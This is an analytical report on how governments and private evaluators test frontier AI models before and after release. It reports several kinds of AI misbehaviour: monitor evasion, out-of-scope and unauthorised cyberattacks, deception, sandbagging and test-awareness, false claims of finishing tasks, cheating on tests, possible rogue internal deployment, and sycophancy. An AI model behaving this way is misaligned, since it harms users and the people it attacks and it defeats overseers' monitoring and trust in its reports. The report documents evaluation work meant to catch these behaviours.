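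AISI had deep access to a version of Opus 4.5 that was not necessarily the final one. Deep access matters in such tests because a model's reasoning may show why it acted as it did. But, as with o1, the results on behaviour may not apply to the released model. AISI also cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this.

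The institute also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

Longer tasks have made short access windows more of a problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included some of AISI's findings on how well people could monitor the model by reading its chain of thought. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the mathematics problems that would take a person 31 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve about half only when the problems would take a person under four minutes. When told to keep its written reasoning within set limits, Astra did so 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

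AISI could not finish testing Astra as an agent, the setting where evasion would matter most. It said the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it made no claim about whether Astra would evade monitors in practice. OpenAI ran such tests itself and found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. At launch, outsiders had only OpenAI's own results on this question.

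AISI also found a fault in its access to Astra. The interface supplied summaries of Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI noted that this could undermine monitoring if it also happened in the live product. A tester using an early interface cannot always tell whether a fault lies in the model, the interface or the final service.

### Testing Astra with safeguards off

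On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, AISI published a separate study of whether the model stays within its instructions. AISI had run the tests before the release, in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that watch for harmful cyber activity and block it) switched off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state more plainly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an out-of-scope attack.

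Switching the classifiers off lets testers see what the model itself tends to do. If the classifiers had been on, a run without an attack could have meant either that Astra did not attempt one or that a classifier blocked the attempt.

But the figure of 29.2% is not the rate at which the released product attacks outsiders. For a task like AISI's, the rate in the product would be roughly:

attacks completed in the product = attacks completed without the safeguards × share of those attacks that the safeguards fail to stop

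AISI measured only the first term. If the safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks, the result would be about 2.9% of runs, and if they stopped 99%, about 0.3%. These figures may be too low, since a blocked agent can try another route. They also apply only to tasks like those in the test, which most users will never set.

OpenAI describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection of abusers. For Astra, it added a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever customers have it use tools. According to Help Net Security, AISI said that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that isolation and monitoring may also be necessary. AISI also warned that these could become less reliable as models get better at escaping.

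Astra may have noticed signs that the simulation was not real and behaved differently as a result. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor might have said no, but many users let agents run unattended, so the automatic reply is not wholly unrealistic.

OpenAI's and AISI's findings differ but can both be true, because the two tested Astra on different kinds of tasks. OpenAI stated in the system card that Astra was better aligned than Sol and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which came from everyday programming. AISI built its scenario around the kind of failure that earlier incidents had revealed, and found that Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Astra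 is also the more skilled attacker, so it would finish more attacks even if it attempted no more of them. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity of other kinds.

The two results show why a government test is worth having even when the developer has tested more. OpenAI's figure is a better measure of ordinary use, while AISI's measures a rare situation with much worse consequences.

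### When the test itself does harm

Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organisations, as Civil Service World reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested.

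OpenAI explained that AISI had switched off the classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability, and had given agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had told the agents which systems they could attack but not how they could use the open internet, and later named this omission as a possible cause.

Each of these choices makes the test a better guide to what a serious attacker could do, but together they left AISI without protections that the released product would have had. The institute has since changed its security arrangements, and it ran its next major cyber test, called Zero Energy, without an internet connection. This is safer, but an agent that cannot download tools may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it.

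### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave each model a starting point on the network but no login details, and asked it to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur describes the results in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut one other run short. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

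AISI published this on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's statement that AISI had tested a pre-release model and that the public version had stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber requests.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

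- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- No security staff were watching the network or responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The test overstated how easily a member of the public could do this with the product. But AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, so the test may have understated what a skilled team could do with a stolen copy of the model.

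Longer runs also require longer access windows. A successful run took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours. Even if testers start all the runs in a round at once, a first round and a second one to correct a fault would take about three and a half days. The institutes needed such a second round for o1, when each attempt was far shorter. As models take on longer tasks, a window that was once enough for a thorough test may allow only one attempt.

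### What the institutes can require

The institutes' arrangements with developers are voluntary. OpenAI called its agreements with both institutes voluntary in September 2025, and AISI described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic the same way that month. A developer can therefore decline to provide a model, provide it late, or choose which version to provide. NIST did not claim any power to delay a release when it announced the 2024 agreements. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over developers.

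Voluntary access has some advantages. Developers might share less about a model's inner workings with a body that could punish them, and the access they have given has sometimes been deep, including the full reasoning of the Claude models. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has little leverage if it needs another week of testing close to a launch date.

It is hard to establish whether a government finding has ever changed a release. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying in December 2025 that the government worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", but he did not name a case. The article also reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a model's safety rules, had risen from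 minutes to several hours over several model generations. This fits the minister's account, but developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

The individual cases don't settle the question either. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet after both institutes had got past the safeguards they tested, and neither Anthropic nor the institutes reported a change in response. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is the clearest example of a finding with practical effect. OpenAI presents it as one of several that led to real security improvements, but the product was already out. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. It tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra between the version AISI tested and the one it released, but didn't say whether AISI's results had prompted this.

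Developers could clear this up by recording in each system card what a government tester found and what the developer changed as a result. OpenAI's card for Astra does part of this by including AISI's findings on monitoring and the limits of AISI's access. OpenAI's card for o1 left out the two institutes' results, which the institutes published themselves 13 days after the launch.

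## Private evaluators: which version they received and for how long

Private evaluators get early access on the same voluntary terms as the government institutes. Three appear often in developers' system cards. METR tests whether a model could replicate without human help or greatly speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, measures how far a model's knowledge and skills could help someone make a biological weapon. Between 2024 and 2026, these evaluators received anything from an early snapshot to the final model, usually for one to three weeks.

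miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published access periods with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected the results. In the table, an asterisk marks the rows that rely on documents quoted in that list. The other rows come from the developers' or evaluators' own reports. A dash means that the source gives no answer.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Version received | Access | Safeguards during the test | Test of the released version |
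|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024* | METR | — | 6 days | — | — |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint | 7 days | — | By OpenAI, with its own automated tests |
| o3, April 2025* | METR | — | 15 days or three weeks | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo | An early snapshot | — | — | By Anthropic, without Apollo's tests |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | The reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking | 3 weeks | — | — |
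| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | An early checkpoint, then the final one | From 4 November; draft report on 14 November | — | METR had the final checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026* | Apollo | Two checkpoints | From 24 January | — | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 2 to 9 April | Filters off, trained refusals on | Planned |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Apollo | A "representative checkpoint" of the final model | — | — | — |
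| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | The final checkpoint | — | With and without refusals | METR had the final checkpoint |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | Several, including a launch candidate | — | With and without refusals | — |

The access periods are approximate. For o3, miclchen quotes OpenAI as saying 15 days and METR as saying three weeks. Evaluators may also spend part of the time waiting for a newer checkpoint or for answers from the developer. All the testing periods in the table are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most such tests.

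A short test limits what an evaluator can conclude. After its six days with o1-preview, METR found that the model did no better than the best public model it had tested, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

### GPT-4.5: an earlier checkpoint for seven days

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint and had access to it for seven days.

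METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time a person would need for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

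METR measured a time horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5. It called its experiments quick and used an agent program tuned for o1, so GPT-4.5 might have done better with a program built for it. Later training could also have changed the result. OpenAI gave METR some of its own test results for comparison. METR's results were consistent with these and placed the model between GPT-4o and o1. METR thought that checking a developer's internal results this way was a promising direction for outside evaluators. It saves time, but OpenAI chose which results to share.

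OpenAI addressed the checkpoint gap with its own automated tests for dangerous abilities, which it ran throughout training, on early post-trained checkpoints, and again on the launched model. It had not reported this final check, which takes little effort, for o1 two months earlier. It did not report a second METR test, so the only evidence on the released version came from OpenAI.

The conclusion was probably still right, because GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, which was already public, on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities. A little more training was also unlikely to turn it into a model that could survive on its own. Seven days with an older version would not be enough for a model closer to a threshold.

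METR's broader objection in the system card was that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a model after it is fully trained, however long they have. It said stronger assurances might require testing during development, checking whether the model underperforms on purpose, and allowing for abilities that the testers failed to draw out.

### Claude Opus 4: a fault in an early snapshot

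Early access gives the developer time to fix what the evaluator finds. In May 2025, Anthropic published Apollo's findings on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. The snapshot deceived people more than any model Apollo had previously studied, and Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally.

Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests of the snapshot. It attributed them mainly to the model's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, and said that later training had largely corrected this. But it had not repeated Apollo's experiments on the final model. Instead, it inferred from its own tests of related behaviour that this model would be no more worrying in Apollo's scenarios than in similar ones.

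Anthropic verified the fix itself, without a second test by Apollo. Its explanation is plausible, since Apollo's scenarios rely on system prompts that push the model hard towards a goal. Anthropic also tested the final model rather than simply assuming that the training had worked. But training can remove a fault in the situations a developer checks and leave it in others, and Apollo had found the fault in situations it had designed itself. A second result from Apollo would have been much stronger evidence than Anthropic's inference. Getting one should have taken much less time than the original work, because the scenarios were already written.

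Later access did not always produce an outside assessment either. According to miclchen, Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken significant time. This left readers without Apollo's judgement on the model, though a hurried all-clear would have been less useful to them.

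### GPT-5: conclusions that depend on the developer's answers

METR had three weeks of access to the reasoning version of GPT-5 before the launch in August 2025. OpenAI shared all the key background information that METR requested and let it read the model's reasoning in some tests. METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to replicate on its own.

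GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, but even the top of that range was far below what METR thought these dangers would require.

A low score is reassuring only if the model was not sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. METR used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to search the records of 789 GPT-5 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. When METR staff read some of the reasoning, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one run, it correctly identified the exact task as one of METR's.

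METR could not resolve the question by testing alone, so it also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". The table shows the assumptions METR had to make, OpenAI's answers, and what would follow if an answer were wrong.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answer | If the answer were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to disguise misbehaviour in its reasoning | Low scores and innocent-looking reasoning would prove little |
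| The model is not much better than its predecessors at sandbagging or sabotage | The measured abilities fit the growth in effective training compute | The model might fool METR's checks |
| OpenAI's researchers have seen nothing that conflicts with METR's results | They knew of no contrary evidence, and of no methods or internal tools that drastically improved performance | METR might have measured only part of the model's ability |

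METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. The answers cover matters that no outsider could learn from a few weeks of prompting a model, but they are still the developer's word about its own product. METR thought that faking the results without detection would have required an unlikely leap in ability, and OpenAI's answers gave METR no reason to expect one.

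METR, unusually, extended its conclusions beyond the checkpoint it had tested. It said they would probably still hold if the model improved further by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. That improvement multiplied the time horizon by 1.5, so another of the same size would bring the model's time horizon to about 3 hours 20 minutes. A last round of training before launch would be unlikely to improve the model that much.

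A margin defined this way has the same weakness as OpenAI's rule on incremental updates, because someone has to test a new version to know whether it falls within the margin. METR acknowledged this problem in its next report on an OpenAI model and decided to state future margins in calendar time or computation.

METR's most important criticism was that it got access too late. The best moment to act on any serious risk it found would already have passed, because a model that can sabotage research or escape human control is dangerous as soon as staff use it or a thief copies it. According to miclchen, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the release. That might have been enough time to postpone the launch, but not to prevent harm from a model the company was already running.

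Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online discussion that the published report left out details of the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions.

Apollo's results for GPT-5 differed widely between versions. GPT-5 took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, half the rate of o3, while the helpful-only version did so in 28%. An evaluator with only the helpful-only version would therefore have reported a rate about seven times as high for what OpenAI presented as the same model. Apollo designs its scenarios to provoke deception, so neither figure predicts how often ordinary users would encounter it.

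### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: a new checkpoint and a bug

The fullest published record of an access window is METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025. According to METR, it went as follows:

- 4 November: METR received an early checkpoint.
- 5 November: It got access to that checkpoint's reasoning and sent OpenAI the assurance checklist.
- 7 November: It received another checkpoint.
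- 10 November: OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- 11 November: OpenAI told METR to treat the checkpoint of 7 November as final.
- 12 November: OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results, and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but it collected its main results after the bug warning, which came only two days before it sent the draft. A reader who saw only "two weeks" in a system card would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was. However, METR did test the final checkpoint, and OpenAI disclosed the bug in time for METR to start again.

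The early checkpoint was still useful. METR staff read its failed runs to find broken tasks, and they used it for three of the five attempts on each of two very long programming projects. All ten attempts failed, regardless of checkpoint.

The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, 1.2 times that of GPT-5 and therefore within the margin METR had set in August. METR then forecast how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months. The basic calculation is:

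future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months of growth / doubling time)

METR assumed that OpenAI might already have had a similar model in internal use 60 days earlier, which adds about two months of growth. With a doubling time of four months, eight months of growth would multiply the horizon by four, to nearly 11 hours. After allowing for uncertainty in the starting point and the growth rate, METR put its worst case at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a horizon under 20 hours, which is less than the dangers it was studying would require.

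A forecast like this covers versions that no evaluator has seen, including those that a company uses internally before release. It fails if progress suddenly speeds up, and METR wrote that it could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computation. METR also said it had assumed that OpenAI's answers to the checklist were true, without independently verifying them.

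OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. According to METR, both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### GPT-5.5: SecureBio's two checkpoints

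SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before the launch. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block biological content, but the checkpoints still had their refusal training. Testing two versions of one model could in principle show how much a few weeks of training changes the results.

SecureBio published benchmark scores only for the later checkpoint, so readers cannot tell whether the model was improving before release. That checkpoint outscored almost all the human experts on four tests of biological knowledge, which range from laboratory troubleshooting to questions that only a few specialists can answer. On a test of practical virology, it scored 52%, more than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

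SecureBio compared the two checkpoints in open-ended conversations. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning them. Both versions usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical details when a request looked dangerous. But the biologists found that the earlier checkpoint would suggest specific changes to a virus if the request already contained its genetic sequence, even though the model had recognised the danger. SecureBio did not report whether the later checkpoint did the same. A second version is useful for findings like this because repeating the request would show whether further training had fixed the problem.

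Refusals made the scores harder to compare. SecureBio often used a "refusal-corrected" score, which counts only the questions that a model answers. On a test about especially dangerous pathogens, the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. The older GPT-5.4 refused 35% but scored higher on the questions it answered. The corrected score is too high if the refused questions are the hardest.

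In a separate test of whether models refuse the right requests, the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4. Some of the difference may also come from the test conditions, because the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of filters that OpenAI had switched off for GPT-5.5. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well the released product would refuse.

A developer that counts refusals can also overestimate how much a model withholds, whichever checkpoint it tests. In protein-design tasks, the checkpoint often refused and then offered a safer alternative that contained much of the forbidden answer. In one task, it refused in every run and still earned points.

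OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarizes SecureBio's findings and says that SecureBio had not systematically tested whether jailbreaks could defeat the model's refusals. OpenAI left out SecureBio's observation that rewording a request could weaken them. This omission is a good reason for evaluators to publish their own reports.

OpenAI acknowledged that the tested checkpoints "differ slightly" from the deployed model. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed version and report any differences "as needed". It would be better to publish the second set of results in any case, because otherwise readers could not tell whether SecureBio had found no important difference or had never run the tests.

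Apollo received what OpenAI called a representative checkpoint of the final GPT-5.5 and compared it with an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint and older models. The representative checkpoint falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. It reasoned about whether it was in an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no separate figures for the earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint, so testing a second version again did not help outsiders see what the last stage of training had changed.

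### GPT-5.6 Sol: the final checkpoint, but no firm result

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving evaluators versions much closer to release. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" (helpful-only) version and the model's full reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to METR's questions about risk.

SecureBio had several checkpoints of the same model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for one "stated to be the representative launch candidate" and for a railfree version of it. The word "stated" matters because an evaluator who reaches a model over the internet cannot inspect its weights and has to trust the developer about which checkpoint it is testing. Repeating a sample of the tests after launch would be a simple way to check.

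METR had the right version but could not reliably measure Sol's time horizon, because the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which Sol cheated. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. For example, it exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
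|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | — |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The usual method gives a figure below the 13-hour worst case METR had forecast for April, but the other two figures are far above even the 20-hour limit, so the forecast may have been right or badly wrong.

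METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR had the exact released checkpoint, but this matters less the more a conclusion rests on such evidence.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic effort to gain power. A future model with a cleaner record might be more worrying, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR can't tell from testing a finished model whether it behaves well or hides its misbehaviour well. METR wrote that checking this required deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

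### Testing the company instead of the release

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Because the assessment was tied to a period rather than a model's launch, it could include unreleased models.

METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used the models. It studied the models' abilities and alignment and how the companies monitored them. Its main conclusion was that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR could not have reached that conclusion by testing a released model alone, because the conclusion depends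 partly on what the agents are allowed to do inside the company and who is watching them.

METR's later proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, divides such an assessment into three parts. Evaluators would examine the developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. They would also consider whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up the company's research. A developer's answers to a checklist are a starting point, but records of real incidents are much harder to explain away.

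A periodic assessment largely avoids the short window before a launch, because evaluators do not have to finish by a release date. It can produce an unfavourable finding while a model is still only in internal use. METR also wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report.

Periodic assessment also creates a new delay. METR's *Featured Research* dates the publication to 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during that gap. A company could also have put a much more capable model into use on 17 March, and METR's next assessment, which covered August to October, would not have examined it for over four months. Periodic assessments therefore can't replace tests of each new version, which can catch a fault in a particular model. The periodic assessments examine the company's general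 ability to keep its models under control.

METR's independence has limits under either arrangement. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, and each company can decline to take part again. An evaluator that depends on continued access may hesitate to publish a harsh conclusion, even if the company never asks it to soften one.

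In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could be well placed to check much of what METR had to take on trust, such as whether training had encouraged a model to hide its reasoning and which checkpoint customers would get. They could also see a fault like the one in Claude Opus 4, follow the training meant to correct it, and repeat the original test on the final model.

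For that to work, embedded evaluators would need access to training records and internal incidents as well as to the models, and the right to publish unfavourable conclusions without the developer's approval. METR did not have that right for conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information, and embedded evaluators would rely on such information far more.

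## Updates after release: GPT-4o in April 2025 and stronger variants

Most outside evaluators finish testing a model before its launch, but developers keep changing it afterward. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and gave it five major updates over the next year, each with new post-training. An update in April 2025 made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI has also released "pro" variants of its models, which spend more computation on each answer, and has published few safety results for them. The re-testing rules barely covered these updates and variants.

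### The GPT-4o update, day by day

The sequence comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two accounts that the company published.

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users.
- Friday 25 April: It completed the rollout, then spent two days watching early usage and feedback.
- Sunday 27 April: Staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects.
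- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: It published a short first account.
- Friday 2 May: It published the longer one.

The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them.

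The new system prompt was only a stopgap. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which explained how OpenAI had trained and checked the update.

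### What OpenAI changed in training

To post-train an update, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on good example answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

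A simplified example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose there are only two signals, and w is the weight on the main one:

reward = w × main score + (1 − w) × user rating

An honest answer has a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.5. A flattering answer has a main score of 0.6 and a user rating of 0.9.

| Weight on the main signal (w) | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
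|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If w starts at 0.9 and three changes each lower it by 0.1, training still favours the honest answer after any one change, but favours flattery after all three. A developer therefore has to test the combined model, even if it has carefully tested each change separately.

### Why the launch went ahead

The problem was with the checks OpenAI ran. It tested the combined model, and its accounts give no sign that it launched a different version.

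| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts | Mathematics, programming, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
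| A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy as a concern, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

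OpenAI had to weigh good scores and positive feedback from users against a few testers' unease. It launched the update because of the user feedback, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had just started training the model on users' approval, so the model was likely to do well in a test that measured approval. People may also enjoy flattery in a single conversation but be worse off after several months of it, which a short test can't show.

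### Would a re-testing rule have caught it?

OpenAI began the rollout nine days after publishing version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpected gain in capability, and OpenAI reported none. The footnote on models fine-tuned from one below the High threshold probably applied too, since OpenAI had just found that even o3 did not reach High in any tracked category. So the framework probably required no new tests, and OpenAI could launch a faulty update without violating the framework.

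The framework's closest category to sycophancy was persuasion, which OpenAI had just removed. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service and monitoring for misuse. An unnamed safety researcher told them this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to people such as children or those who know little about AI.

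The GPT-4o update supports Radsch's concern about vulnerable users. Terms of service can restrain someone who uses a model to manipulate others, but the users here had done nothing wrong. Testing under the old persuasion category might still have missed the problem, because persuasion tests usually measure whether a model can change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with what they already think.

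The other developers' triggers would have worked no better. A round of post-training adds little computation, so a rule triggered by a fourfold or sixfold increase in compute would not have applied. With five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, a six-month rule would have allowed several between tests. Even if a test had been due on 24 April, it would have measured skills such as hacking and virology, which can stay the same while a model becomes more flattering.

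A test for sycophancy has to measure what a model does by default across many ordinary conversations, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities measure the most a model can do when pushed. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, OpenAI describes a method closer to what a sycophancy test needs. It used real conversations with the previous model to predict how often the new one would break OpenAI's content policies. For harassment, the estimate was 0.0466% of outputs, or about one in 2,100, before other safeguards. OpenAI wrote that in earlier research this method had been able to predict whether real rates would rise very significantly.

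There is a good argument for keeping sycophancy out of the Preparedness Framework, which covers only severe harm. The framework tracks a harm only if it is immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI reversed this update in about a day, although it could not reverse anything users had done on the model's advice. But a separate process for behaviour needs suitable tests and the authority to stop a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mainly to track progress, not to block releases.

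### The rules OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
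- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle.

The first commitment is stronger than a trigger because it applies to every launch, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether an update is large enough to matter. OpenAI got that judgement wrong in April. But the company did not set a score at which it would stop a launch, or promise to publish the test results for each update.

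OpenAI published sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August. On a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

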